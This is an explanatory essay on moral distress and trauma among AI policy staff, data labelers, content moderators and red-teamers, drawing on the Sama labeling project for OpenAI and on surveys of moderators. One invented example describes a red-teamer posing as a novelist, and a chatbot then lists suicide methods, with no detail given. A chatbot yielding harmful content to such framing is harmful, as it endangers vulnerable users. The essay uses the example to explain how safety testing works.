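# Moral Distress Among People Who Teach AI Systems How to Handle Harm

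## What moral distress is and who tells AI systems how to treat harm

Moral distress is the distress people feel when rules or superiors keep them from doing what they believe is right. The ethicist Andrew Jameton introduced the term in 1984, in a book about nurses, and researchers have since applied it to pharmacists, social workers, vets and others. It also fits the newer work of teaching chatbots and content filters which messages and images to treat as harmful. Policy staff, who are usually employees of the technology company itself, write the rules. Data labelers tag, rate or write the examples from which the systems learn. Content moderators decide whether posts on a platform break its rules, and companies can reuse those decisions as training examples. Red-teamers test a system by trying to make it produce harmful output. Many labelers and moderators work for outsourcing firms that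 technology companies hire.

Much of the material these workers see is cruel, and looking at it can make them ill. They also spend all day judging harm under rules that most of them did not write and cannot change.

### One rule, from draft to revision

In an invented but ordinary case, a company wants its chatbot to respond safely to users who talk about suicide. The steps below are simplified, and companies arrange them in different ways.

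Policy staff start by choosing between harms. A chatbot that talks freely about suicide may say something that pushes a user closer to it, while one that refuses the subject may leave the user alone at the worst moment. Suppose the staff decide that the reply must contain no information about methods, must express concern and must give the number of a crisis line, after which the chatbot may end the conversation. By letting it end the conversation, they accept that a user may feel dismissed in order to avoid a long exchange that goes wrong. Nobody else on the path has as much power over the rule as the staff who draft it, though executives and lawyers can overrule them, which may distress the staff too.

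A rule that short is too vague for labeling. Labelers can't tell from it whether the name of a bridge counts as information about methods, or how to treat a nurse's question about which overdoses are dangerous. So the staff expand the rule into guidelines, with definitions, worked examples and an order of priority for cases where two rules conflict. The rules, guidelines and labels together form the specification, which is everything used to tell the system how to handle harm.

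Labelers then go through conversations one by one and mark each reply as acceptable or not. They decide far more individual cases than the policy staff ever see, and they use their own judgment where the guidelines leave gaps. In Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024), Zach Robertson, a doctoral student who led a project on the ethics of labeling, calls this the stage "where we add in our values as a society". That is only partly right, because quality control limits how much anyone's values can affect the labels. A company may mix in items whose answers it has already fixed and score each labeler against them, or give the same item to three people and keep the majority answer. Under these checks, a labeler who thinks a rule is wrong and labels accordingly looks the same in the statistics as a careless one. She cannot change the rule, but if the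 software has a comment field, she can leave an objection that somebody may read.

Engineers then train a classifier, a model that sorts material into categories such as allowed and harmful, by adjusting its internal numbers until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. The finished classifier gives each new message a score, say between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the score above which the system blocks it. A low cut-off blocks more harmless messages, and a high one lets more harmful messages through. Whoever chooses the cut-off is therefore also making a decision about harm, perhaps without thinking of it as one. For a chatbot, the training favors replies like those that labelers marked acceptable. Neither kind of training uses the labelers' doubts about their labels.

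Moderators can end up teaching a system without holding a labeling job at all. Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators*, describe how companies recycle moderation decisions into training data. (Their work is a review of earlier research, and two of its authors worked at TaskUs, an outsourcing firm.)

Finally, a red-teamer tests the chatbot. He writes as a suicidal teenager, then in slang, then as a novelist who wants a realistic scene, and the chatbot gives the novelist a list of methods. The red-teamer decides where to push and how serious each failure is. He has more influence than a labeler because a transcript of the chatbot breaking the rule is hard to dismiss, but he cannot order a fix. Policy staff and engineers can rewrite the rule, commission new labels to cover the gap, move the cut-off, or release the chatbot with the flaw.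 If they rewrite the rule, some of the old labels no longer match it, and labelers may have to read the same material again. Steiger and colleagues point out that changing policies keep creating this kind of human work.

### Moral distress and moral injury

Jameton (2017), in *What Moral Distress in Nursing History Could Suggest about the Future*, recalls that the concept of moral distress grew out of stories his students told in class. Some of the students were senior nurses who regretted procedures they had performed on dying patients. A common case was suctioning patients who had spent weeks on a respirator and would not live to leave the hospital. The nurses thought the treatment was futile, but their job required them to give it.

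He divides the concept into psychological distress, a constraint on action, and knowledge of the right thing to do. Critics have questioned all three parts. The feeling may just be guilt or regret under a new name. The nurse may have been able to refuse, with the constraint lying partly in how she saw her position. And she may have firmly believed she knew what was right without actually knowing it. This last objection matters a lot for AI work, because a labeler who thinks a reply is dangerous may be mistaken, and the policy staff may have consulted suicide researchers she has never heard of. She suffers either way, so her distress alone is weak evidence that the rule is bad.

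Jameton distinguished moral distress from moral dilemmas, in which a person cannot tell which option is right. In moral distress, as he described it in 1984, the person knows what is right, but institutional constraints make it "nearly impossible" to do it. According to *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder* (2025), a paper by researchers in psychiatry and public health, he feared that describing such situations as dilemmas would soften criticism of the institutions and colleagues who obstructed nurses. The same paper proposes a much wider definition that includes dilemmas and almost any distress over an experience that disturbs a person's sense of right and wrong.

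The narrow definition is more useful here. Steiger and colleagues mention a volunteer moderator on a Reddit history forum who had a crisis of conscience over whether to remove posts that, in the moderator's view, humiliated women again. The volunteers were free to remove the posts, so more discussion might have settled their dilemma. The policy staff who drafted the suicide rule also faced a dilemma. A labeler who disagrees with that rule has already made up her mind, and more discussion helps her only if it can change the rule.

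Moral injury lasts longer than moral distress. It is guilt, shame or loss of trust that stays with people after they do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs, or after those in authority betray them. This definition combines two accounts based on work with American veterans. Shay (2014), in *Moral Injury*, draws on twenty years as a psychiatrist to Vietnam veterans in Boston. He requires a betrayal of what is right, by someone who holds legitimate authority, in a high-stakes situation. Litz, Stein and colleagues (2009), in *Moral injury and moral repair in war veterans*, include doing, failing to prevent, witnessing or even learning about acts that "transgress deeply held moral beliefs and expectations".

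Shay says the two versions differ in who commits the wrong. In his it is a powerholder and in the other it is oneself, although the wording of the other version plainly covers other people's acts too. Both forms can also occur together, and Shay's example is a Marine who obeys an order to leave a wounded comrade behind.

In the model of Litz and colleagues, whether a bad act causes lasting injury depends a lot on how people explain the act to themselves. People who blame the extraordinary demands of one time and place can eventually see the act as part of an otherwise decent life, while those who blame a permanent flaw in their own character feel shame and withdraw from people who might have persuaded them otherwise. Many moderators work under non-disclosure agreements that forbid them to discuss the job. If the model holds outside the army, these agreements block one route to recovery, but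 office workers are in a very different situation from soldiers, so the model may not apply to them.

### Secondary trauma, PTSD and burnout

Secondary trauma means trauma symptoms caused by exposure to other people's suffering, including through text, images and video. A person can develop it without having done anything wrong or disagreed with anyone. Typical symptoms include intrusions, which are unwanted thoughts or images of the material that return unprompted. Steiger and colleagues cite a report from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplies language data to researchers, that intensive work on even regular news articles gave some labelers nightmares.

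Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a formal diagnosis, and *Highlights of Changes from DSM-IV to DSM-5* reprints its criteria from the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. The person must have been exposed to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. They must also have at least one intrusion symptom, one avoidance symptom, two negative changes in thinking or mood, and two changes in arousal, such as poor sleep or constant watchfulness. The symptoms must last more than a month, cause significant distress or impairment, and not be due to drugs, alcohol or another illness.

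A person can meet the exposure criterion for PTSD through repeated or extreme contact with the details of traumatic events. The manual excludes contact through electronic media, television, movies or pictures, "unless this exposure is work related". Watching beheading videos can therefore count for a moderator who does it as a job, but not for someone who watches them outside work. A labeler who reads accounts of real abuse on a screen also seems to fit the wording. Abuse made up by a chatbot and hate speech that contains no threat fit less easily, because the criterion refers to actual or threatened events. A person who meets the exposure criterion must also have symptoms to be diagnosed with PTSD.

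PTSD overlaps with moral injury, since persistent guilt or shame can count toward a PTSD diagnosis. But researchers generally describe PTSD as a response to threat, whereas moral injury always involves a judgment about right and wrong and may involve no fear. Shay argues that the PTSD diagnosis captures neither form of moral injury.

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM, has no diagnosis of moral injury. In September 2025 the association widened an existing category to "Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem", which covers problems that deserve clinical attention but are not disorders. The Human Flourishing Program (2025), a Harvard research group that had worked for the change, announced it as recognition of moral injury.

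Burnout is a separate concept. WHO's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) defines it as a syndrome resulting from chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed, and classes it as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition. It involves exhaustion, mental distance from the job or cynicism about it, and a sense of getting little done. Someone who sorts photographs of shoes against a punishing quota can burn out. Quotas and accuracy targets also strain moderators by raising the demands of the job while reducing their control over it. Some writers, however, use "burnout" for the effect of continual exposure to traumatic material, so a burnout score is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

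### One labeler, three tasks

Imagine a labeler called Dina, who gets three tasks in one shift.

She first reads a graphic report of child abuse and tags it by type and severity. She doesn't object to the task, because a filter needs such examples, but that night parts of the report come back to her. Her distress comes from *exposure*, and if it persists, the likely result is secondary trauma or PTSD. Workers can also be given such material without warning. The worker-run group Turkopticon told the Stanford HAI students about a worker who had to classify images of suicide without guidance or informed consent.

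Next she writes a message in the voice of a man threatening his former partner, so that engineers can test whether the chatbot will help him sharpen it. No one will ever receive the message, but she wrote it, and she is a little disturbed by how easily the words came. This is *participation*. The definition in Litz and colleagues can cover it, since it includes subtle acts and reactions that violate a person's moral code on later reflection. Their review also gives some reason to think that doing something affects people differently from seeing it. In one study of Vietnam veterans, those who had killed but seen light combat had more PTSD symptoms than those who had seen heavy combat but not killed. Writing a test message is nothing like killing, so this supports only a guess that writing abuse may affect people differently from reading it.

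In Dina's last item, a user has written that he wants to die, and the chatbot has expressed sorrow, given him the number of a crisis line and ended the conversation. Under the guidelines, that reply is acceptable. Dina thinks it is dangerous to end the conversation at that point, but she marks the reply acceptable because any other answer counts as an error and lowers her accuracy score. The item contains nothing graphic. Her distress comes from *constraint*, and it is moral distress in Jameton's sense. If she later learned that managers knew the rule was hurting users and kept it to save money, her case would be closer to the betrayal that Shay describes.

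Real tasks combine these sources. If Dina isn't allowed to refuse to write the threat, the second task also involves constraint. The abuse report could cause her moral injury if she learned that nobody had tried to help the child.

The distinction matters most when a company tries to help. Shorter shifts and fewer abuse reports reduce the amount of disturbing material she sees, which may ease her nightmares, but they don't change the reply to the suicidal user. Letting labelers challenge a rule and get an answer might help with that reply, though it wouldn't help with the nightmares. For the threatening message, it might help to let her refuse or to explain that the test protects real women. A similar explanation works poorly for the suicide rule because she doubts that the rule protects anyone.

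Therapy has a similar problem. Prolonged exposure therapy, a common treatment for PTSD, has patients return to the traumatic memory until the fear fades. *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder* argues that the therapy will not be especially helpful for moral injury if it leaves guilt, shame or betrayal unaddressed. Mattson, Peteet and Maguen (2026) add that the patient's moral judgment may be accurate, so a therapist who hurries to correct it risks dismissing a sound objection. Jameton describes remedies for nurses that range from comforting the individual to changing the organization. Comfort may well help Dina, but it will not change the chatbot's reply, which remains a problem if she is right about it.

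Some remedies reduce one source of distress but add another. The Stanford HAI project suggests that red-teaming may give workers more agency than content moderation does. Red-teamers are plausibly less constrained, but they may spend whole days writing the sort of message that Dina wrote once. According to research on Reddit that Steiger and colleagues review, automatic filters can spare moderators some offensive material but leave them anxious about the filters' mistakes.

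## Labeling abuse in Nairobi for OpenAI's toxicity filter

In November 2021, a year before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI began sending descriptions of abuse to workers in Nairobi employed by Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco. The workers labeled the text so that OpenAI could train a classifier to recognize such descriptions. Perrigo (2023) reconstructed the project for TIME magazine in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, using interviews with four anonymous Sama employees and hundreds of pages of internal documents.

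GPT-3, the model that came before ChatGPT, was trained on hundreds of billions of words of internet text and was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. Nobody could clean that much text by hand, but a classifier trained on enough labeled examples could find similar passages in the training data of later models. It could also check the chatbot's output before it reached a user. OpenAI confirmed to Perrigo that the work in Kenya contributed to both uses.

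### The work

According to the documents, OpenAI signed three contracts worth about $200,000 in total and paid Sama $12.50 per hour of labeling. OpenAI put the value at about $150,000, and both companies said OpenAI never paid the full $200,000 because the work stopped early. Three teams did the labeling, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

Some of the workers had spent their first months at Sama marking traffic signs and trees in street images. Two of them did not know at first that their new client was OpenAI, according to The Wall Street Journal's podcast episode *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023). The passages they labeled came partly from the internet and partly from AI systems, and OpenAI's researchers looked through them before sending them on. Early passages were at most two sentences long, while later ones could be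 five or six paragraphs. If a passage was sexual, the labeler also had to choose a subcategory, such as incest.

Sometimes the right label was unclear. In March 2022 a labeler had to classify an erotic story in which a character is plainly raped but later begins to reciprocate. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether it counted as sexual violence. Perrigo found no answer in the document that records her question, and OpenAI declined to comment. A filter trained on the wrong answer might learn that a rape doesn't count as sexual violence if the victim later reciprocates. The labeler seems to have been unsure what the rule required, which is different from objecting to it. She did not respond to an interview request, so it is unknown whether this troubled her.

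### Disputed figures

Two of the workers have since spoken publicly at length. Richard Mathenge led a team that labeled sexual content, and Mophat Okinyi was a quality analyst on the team, checking other people's labels. Both appear in TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT*. Mathenge also spoke to Wangari (2024) for *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions*, an article in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, and Okinyi gave an interview titled *The Human Cost of AI*. Their figures differ from Sama's and from each other's.

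| | Figure | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Workers on the project | About three dozen | Perrigo |
| | About 50 | The Wall Street Journal |
| Hourly pay | $1.32 to $2 after tax | Perrigo, who saw payslips |
| | $1.46 to $3.74 after tax | Sama, to Perrigo |
| | About $1.50 to $3.75 | The Wall Street Journal |
| | About $1, sometimes less | Mathenge, in TheWrap |
| Daily load | 70 passages | Sama, to Perrigo |
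| | 150 to 250 passages | Three employees, to Perrigo |
| | More than 700 texts | Okinyi, in *The Human Cost of AI* |
| | 250 to 350 pages | Mathenge, to Wangari |

Quartz's *OpenAI underpaid 200 Kenyans to perfect ChatGPT* gives a much higher number of workers in its headline. The figure may be a mix-up with the roughly 200 jobs Sama cut when it stopped moderating posts for Facebook.

The reported pay figures may differ partly because each party counts different things. Junior labelers told Perrigo that they earned a basic salary of $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material. The salary alone is around 90 cents an hour, close to Mathenge's figure. Sama also gave a monthly range of $210 to $323, which Condia quotes. At nine hours a day, five days a week, that is roughly $1.10 to $1.70 an hour. This is well below the top of the hourly range Sama gave Perrigo, though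 the monthly range may cover other jobs or leave out bonuses.

The daily load matters more here because it determines how much disturbing material a worker sees. Over a nine-hour shift, 70 passages allow nearly eight minutes each, and 700 allow about 46 seconds. Both figures could be accurate, since Sama described what it asked for and Okinyi described what he could get through. Okinyi was also checking labels, and the passages were much shorter at the start. But a researcher relating exposure to symptoms on this project would have to start from estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

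The parties also disagree about counseling. All four employees who spoke to Perrigo were entitled to see counselors, but they said the sessions were unhelpful and were rare because of the pressure to be productive. Two said they could attend only group sessions, and one said managers repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions. Sama replied that workers could see licensed therapists at any time, alone or in groups. Okinyi told The Wall Street Journal that after he had spent a day reading such texts, a counselor would ask him how his day had been. Mathenge thought the counselor was unqualified.

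OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health, and that OpenAI had set no productivity targets. It said it had understood that Sama offered individual counseling, limited exposure to explicit content and let workers opt out of any task without penalty. Sama told The Wall Street Journal that it also provided rooms for prayer and meditation, and that its leaders had been unaware of the psychological effect on workers. The monthly bonus for explicit content, however, suggests that someone at Sama expected the work to be unpleasant.

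### Why Sama withdrew

In February 2022, Sama began a separate pilot project for OpenAI to collect violent and sexual images. It delivered a batch of 1,400, for which OpenAI paid $787.50. According to a billing document that Perrigo saw, some of them were in OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Within weeks, Sama canceled all its work for OpenAI, eight months earlier than planned.

Sama said that OpenAI added instructions about illegal categories after the pilot had begun, and that its staff in East Africa raised concerns with executives "right away". Sama said it then ended the pilot, gave notice that it would end its other work for OpenAI, and dismissed the people who had accepted the request without proper checks. OpenAI called it a miscommunication. It said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse and had not opened the files, so it could not confirm what they contained.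 Four employees told Perrigo that their managers gave bad publicity as the reason for ending the work, though both reasons could be true. TIME had published an investigation of Sama's moderation work for Facebook on February 14, and three days later Sama's chief executive wrote to colleagues that the OpenAI work would wind down.

If Sama's version is right, this is the only point in the story where people on the project objected on moral grounds and got their way. But they objected to collecting illegal images, not to any rule for labeling text, and the law supported their objection.

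The text labelers had no say in the decision. One recalled managers explaining that Sama didn't want to expose them to such content again. "We replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families," the labeler told Perrigo. Most of the labelers moved to other projects that didn't pay the explicit-content bonus, and some lost their jobs. Sama delivered its last labels in March 2022. In January 2023 it announced that it would stop all content moderation, and eight days later TIME published Perrigo's investigation.

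### Okinyi and Mathenge

Okinyi says the work gave him insomnia, anxiety, depression and panic attacks. He had recently married a woman with a young daughter, and he began avoiding the girl because seeing her reminded him of what he had read. He didn't tell his wife what the job was, for fear of frightening her. One evening she asked him to bring home fish for dinner, and when he arrived with three pieces, she and the girl had gone. He says she told him he had changed and she no longer understood him.

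Mathenge had a similar reaction to children. He told Wangari that when he came home and saw them running around, he would wonder whether the texts could have been about them. Alex Kairu, who labeled violent passages, told The Wall Street Journal that he had nightmares and asked his brother to stay with him before he slept. Such intrusions, and Okinyi's avoidance of the child who triggered his, fit secondary trauma from exposure to the texts. But these are the men's own descriptions, and none of the articles reports a questionnaire score or a clinical examination.

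Okinyi's and Mathenge's accounts show little sign of moral distress in Jameton's sense. Neither complains that a guideline forced him to call something harmless when he thought it dangerous. Both agreed with the purpose of the filter, and still do. Mathenge told TheWrap that he and his colleagues are "very proud", and Okinyi said he feels good seeing people around the world use ChatGPT, although "making it safe destroyed my family".

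Their moral complaint is about how the companies treated them. Okinyi asks himself, "Was my input worth what I received in return?" In *The Human Cost of AI* he speaks of "corrupt leaders" who denied the workers mental health support, and argues that AI can't be ethical if companies train it by exploiting poor people. This complaint is closer to the betrayal in Shay's version of moral injury. Mathenge could also have felt moral distress as a team leader. He could tell that his team was becoming withdrawn and didn't want to come to work, while the targets, which he calls exaggerated, stayed in place. But the interviews don't record whether he tried to protect them or felt guilty that he couldn't.

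The timing makes it hard to judge whether pride in the product protects people. ChatGPT came out about eight months after the project ended, and the workers had not been sure what they were helping to build, so Okinyi's pride in it could not have comforted him while he was reading.

These accounts are good evidence of what the passages contained, because people on different teams describe similar material and the documents match their descriptions. They are also the best available evidence of how the workers judged the job. They don't show how many other labelers became ill, or whether reading the texts, rather than low pay, the pandemic or losing the work, caused a particular breakdown or divorce. (Okinyi's wife declined to comment.) The same few men appear in many of the articles, so there are fewer witnesses than the number of articles suggests. These men were also campaigning for better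 conditions, which gave them a reason to stress the harm, just as Sama had a reason to play it down. Nobody reports comparing the labels they made on good and bad days, so the accounts don't show whether distress changed what the filter learned.

### The petition to parliament

On July 11, 2023, Mathenge, Okinyi, Kairu and team leader Bill Mulinya petitioned Kenya's National Assembly. They alleged that their contracts had not described the job properly and that the work had left them with PTSD, depression and other illnesses. They also alleged that they had received no psychosocial support, a stronger claim than Okinyi and Mathenge made to reporters, when they described the counseling as poor.

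The workers asked parliament to investigate Sama and similar firms, regulate the outsourcing of harmful technology work, and legally recognize exposure to harmful content as an occupational hazard, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*. None of the demands in that article would give labelers a say in the rules they apply. In ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition*, OpenAI acknowledged that this was "challenging work", called the workers' efforts immensely valuable and said it had its own wellness standards for labelers. It did not answer the workers' specific claims about their health.

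Parliament seems not to have acted on the petition. It is not among the 118 entries in the Kenyan National Assembly's *Petitions Tracker 2026* (2026), which covers petitions presented to the House from November 2022 to August 20, 2026. The tracker does include a petition to ban TikTok that was presented five weeks after the workers filed theirs, and the House adopted a committee report on that petition in February 2026. The tracker gives no reason for the absence of the workers' petition. Its numbering for 2023 has gaps, including 37 to 39, so one guess is that the petition may have received a number but advanced no further.

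Meanwhile, the government has backed a bill that would shield international companies from lawsuits over labor and human rights violations, and 35 tech workers have challenged it in the High Court, according to Mutura (2025) in *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown*. The bill was still before parliament in December 2025, when Fairwork (2025), an Oxford project that rates working conditions, published a report on Sama.

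### Michael Geoffrey Asia's second job

Michael Geoffrey Asia, another Kenyan data worker, had one job similar to Okinyi's and one very different. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, an article for the technology site 404 Media, reports that Asia spent eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame for an AI data labeling company, then worked a second shift exchanging sexual messages with people he believed were real and lonely. Asia, now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan workers' group, told Koebler that he lost the ability to respond sexually to his wife. Koebler reports that Asia also had insomnia and PTSD. Because he did both jobs during the same months, his symptoms can't be attributed to one or the other.

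The source of Asia's guilt is easier to identify. In *The Quiet Cost of Emotional Labor* (2025), he describes playing three to five invented characters at once for New Media Services, at five cents a message. He might be a student named Jessica in one window and a man from Florida in another. He often took over conversations that colleagues had started days earlier, and users were not supposed to notice. They told him about their divorces and their fear of dying alone, and he answered with affection he didn't feel, because the company earned more the longer they kept chatting.

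Asia is a Christian who served at his church, and he believed that deception harms both the liar and the person deceived. The platform did not let him refuse or skip conversations. He had signed a non-disclosure agreement, so his wife thought he was answering technical support requests. Some of his distress came from sexual messages that repelled him, but he also writes that he was taking people's money, trust and hope and "giving them nothing real in return". He was taking part in something he thought wrong, under rules that kept him from stopping, which is much closer to moral distress than anything Okinyi or Mathenge describes. His guilt and his sense of having lost himself, which he says has never left him, also resemble moral injury.

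Nobody would have stopped Asia from quitting, but his rent was weeks overdue and he had young children. Jameton's critics would ask how much of the constraint lay in the rules and how much in how he saw his options. His account can't settle that, but it shows fairly clearly that he believed he was hurting the people he wrote to. Okinyi could at least tell himself that his work protected strangers.

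It is unclear how much this second job had to do with AI. Koebler calls Asia the human labor behind AI sex bots, but Asia only suspected that the company was using his messages to train artificial companions, or that some users had paid for a chatbot and were getting him instead. Users sometimes asked whether he was real, and the company never told him what users believed.

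## Content moderators: surveys, interviews and clinical diagnoses

Okinyi, Mathenge and Kairu described their own symptoms, and the accounts of their project contain no questionnaire scores. Researchers have used questionnaires to measure symptoms in content moderators, a much larger group who do similar work, and have occasionally diagnosed them. *The Psychological Impacts of Content Moderation on Content Moderators* (Spence, Bifulco and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of more than 100,000 paid moderators worldwide in 2014. Researchers can also reach moderators through unions and online groups, and lawsuits, including one that Facebook settled for $52 million in 2020, have drawn attention to moderators' health.

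Companies can also reuse moderators' decisions to train classifiers. Jeffrey DeMarco, who worked on several of the studies below, says in Middlesex University's *New MDX study reveals impact of moderating harmful online content* that all of the moderators' work feeds into algorithms and large language models. Outsiders cannot easily check whether all of it does. Moderators judge real posts, often images and videos, while the Nairobi team read text, some of it machine-generated, so rates of illness among moderators are only a rough guide to what labelers suffer.

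### Screening scores and diagnoses

Most of the numbers come from questionnaires that moderators fill in about themselves. Several studies use the CORE-10, a measure of general distress. A person rates ten statements about the past week, such as having felt tense or anxious, from 0 to 4. The statements cover anxiety, depression, trauma, physical problems, everyday functioning and risk to oneself. A total of 10 or less counts as normal, 13 or more often goes with depression, and 25 or more counts as severe. The maximum is 40, although *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 35. This mistake doesn't change anyone's score, and it may come from an earlier study that the paper uses for comparison, where the highest score anyone reached was 35.

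The PHQ-9 measures depression. People rate nine symptoms from 0 to 3 based on the past two weeks, and a total of 10 or more out of 27 suggests major depression. The PDS-5 measures PTSD. People first report any traumatic events in their lives and then rate their symptoms over the past two weeks, and a score of 27.5 or more suggests PTSD.

Screening questionnaires catch many people who are ill but also some who are not, so a score above the cut-off is not a diagnosis. A diagnosis requires a trained interviewer to go through the full criteria with the person. This takes a specialist's time, and few studies of moderators do it.

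Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, used both methods on the same people. The researchers are psychologists at the University of Washington. Microsoft paid for the research but, they say, had no part in the design or analysis. They recruited 19 moderators around Seattle and a comparison group of 26 people who labeled data or did technical support and did not expect to see anything disturbing. The two groups were similar in age, education and income. Doctoral trainees interviewed and assessed everyone, and licensed psychologists reviewed their judgments each week.

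| | Moderators (19) | Comparison group (26) |
|---|---|---|
| PTSD, questionnaire above cut-off | 5 (26%) | 4 (15%) |
| PTSD, diagnosed by interview | 1 (5%) | 0 |
| Depression, questionnaire above cut-off | 8 (42%) | 8 (31%) |
| Any current mood disorder, diagnosed by interview | 3 (16%) | 0 |
| Major depression in the past, diagnosed by interview | 11 (58%) | 7 (27%) |
| Moderate or worse physical symptoms, questionnaire | 17 (89%) | 13 (50%) |
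| Hazardous drinking, questionnaire | 2 (11%) | 10 (38%) |

Five moderators had questionnaire scores that indicated probable PTSD, but interviewers diagnosed it in one. In this small group, reading "26 percent probable PTSD" as "26 percent have PTSD" would greatly overstate the number of cases.

Some of the large effect sizes also rest on very few cases. Gauthier and colleagues report that moderators were eight times as likely as the comparison group to have a current mood disorder (a risk ratio of 8.22), but only three moderators had one, compared with nobody in the comparison group. A risk ratio can't be calculated against zero cases without adjusting the numbers, and one more case in the comparison group would have made it much smaller. Three months later, the groups no longer differed on mood disorders.

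Interviewers rated PTSD symptoms as 1.5 standard deviations more severe in the moderators than in the comparison group, a very large difference, and it was still 1.2 at the three-month follow-up. But the moderators averaged only 5.6 points on a scale that runs to 80, and the comparison group averaged 0.04. Interviewers rated symptoms only in people who had experienced a qualifying trauma. All 19 moderators had seen material at work that might qualify, but only one of the 26 people in the comparison group had. The comparison group would average 0.04 if one person scored 1 and the other 25 scored 0. So the gap seems to largely reflect who counted as traumatized. The groups did not differ significantly on the questionnaire, where most of the comparison group reported some trauma in their lives.

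The finding on past depression is harder to explain away, with a risk ratio of 2.15 based on 11 cases against 7. But the researchers did not assess anyone before they became moderators, so some of these episodes may have predated the job.

### How common high scores are

Gauthier and colleagues also surveyed 166 moderators in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, whom they reached through contractors of a major technology company. The study had no clinical interviews and no comparison group. About 26 percent of the moderators scored above the cut-off for PTSD and 48.5 percent above the cut-off for depression. Moderate or worse physical symptoms, such as headaches and stomach trouble, affected 69 percent, and 18 percent reported hazardous drinking. On average, the moderators reported 13 intrusions in two weeks.

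Forty-three people, or 26 percent of the full sample, had probable PTSD. In one passage the paper describes this as about half the sample, but that figure, 47.8 percent, is their share of the 90 people who reported a qualifying trauma.

Gauthier and colleagues compare their PTSD rates with estimates for the general population, which range from 0.2 to 8.4 percent over a year. This comparison is unfair because the moderators' rates come from screening scores, while the population estimates are rates of the disorder itself. The one diagnosis among 19 moderators in Seattle, about 5 percent, falls inside the population range. For depression, the Seattle comparison group is a better baseline for such workers. Its members did no moderation, and 31 percent of them scored above the cut-off. The researchers collected their data between June 2021 and August 2024, partly during the pandemic, and wonder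 whether support staff who deal with frustrated customers all day are a healthy comparison group.

Two British-led surveys using the CORE-10 had similar results. For *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (2024), Spence and colleagues recruited moderators through professional networks and social media. Of the 188 who completed the CORE-10, most of them in Europe, 34.6 percent had moderate to severe distress and 47.6 percent scored 13 or more, the level associated with depression. The response rate is unknown, and moderators in distress may have been more likely to respond.

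Spence and DeMarco (2025) avoided that problem in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* by surveying a single company in the entertainment industry, where 160 of about 200 moderators took part. Of these, 24.4 percent had moderate to severe distress and about 34 percent scored 13 or more. The rates in the preprint were higher, at 33.8 and 46.3 percent, and both sets are in circulation. A weakness of surveying inside a company is its involvement in the study. Managers passed on the survey link, and the company approved the final manuscript.

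Of the 89 moderators who had moved from the company's customer support, where they answered players' complaints about their accounts, half said their well-being had improved since they changed jobs.

### Moderators in Africa

The worst scores come from a survey by Abdelkadir and colleagues of 134 moderators from 12 African countries, most of whom worked or had worked on Facebook, Instagram or TikTok for outsourcing firms. The team, which includes former moderators, one of whom is a clinical psychologist, also interviewed 15 of those surveyed. The average CORE-10 score was 21.9. Fifty-five percent scored above about 20, which the researchers call moderate to severe, and 35 percent were in the severe range.

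| Group | Number | Average CORE-10 score | Moderate to severe or worse (Abdelkadir's cut-off) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former Meta moderators, Africa | 49 | 25.9 | 78% |
| Former TikTok moderators, Africa | 34 | 21.1 | 47% |
| Current TikTok moderators, Africa | 44 | 17.2 | 32% |
| Entertainment company (Spence and DeMarco) | 160 | 10.7 | not given |

Abdelkadir and colleagues report an average of 21.1, with 47 percent above the cut-off, for all 78 TikTok moderators. These figures are identical to those for the 34 who had left, and they can't be right for the whole group. Forty-seven percent of 78 is 37 people, and adding the 38 from Meta makes 75, one more than the total for the whole survey. Combining the results for current and former TikTok moderators gives an average of about 18.9, with 38 percent above the cut-off.

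The gap in distress between the platforms therefore looks larger than the paper suggests, but the platforms themselves may explain little of it. The researchers recruited no current Meta moderators, because Meta had moved the work to a secret site and the researchers feared it would watch anyone who took part. All the Meta moderators in the survey had left the job, most of them in 2023, when Sama laid off its Facebook team. After the researchers adjusted for employment, exposure and some other differences, distress did not differ significantly between platforms.

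Former TikTok moderators scored about four points higher than current ones, a difference of about half a standard deviation. This may be a sign of lasting harm, as Abdelkadir and colleagues believe, and several interviewees said they felt worse after leaving. Jelani, who had moderated for Meta, described flashbacks, a fear of blood, and avoiding his daughter and partner so as not to burden them. But moderators who are already ill may be more likely to leave, and those who leave often lose their income. Former moderators with another job scored 4.1 points lower than those without one, which is as large as the gap between current and former workers. One interviewee believed that firms had blacklisted him for suing his old employer. None of these studies followed the same people from their first day until after they left, as would be needed to separate these explanations.

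The comparison with other regions has similar problems. Abdelkadir and colleagues compare their average of 21.9 with the 10.7 in Spence and DeMarco's study, which they describe as a global survey. That study covered moderators at one company, nearly all in Asia and North America and none in Africa. Of these moderators, 29 percent saw distressing material every day, whereas 66 percent of the African moderators saw it several times a day. All the moderators in Spence and DeMarco's study still had their jobs, while 62 percent of the African sample had left theirs.

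The two papers also define "moderate to severe" differently. Spence and DeMarco appear to use a threshold of 15 points, and Abdelkadir and colleagues 20. At the 15-point threshold, about 64 percent of current TikTok moderators were at least moderately distressed, compared with 24 percent at the entertainment company. The gap remains in this fairer comparison but is much smaller, with an average score of 17.2 instead of 21.9.

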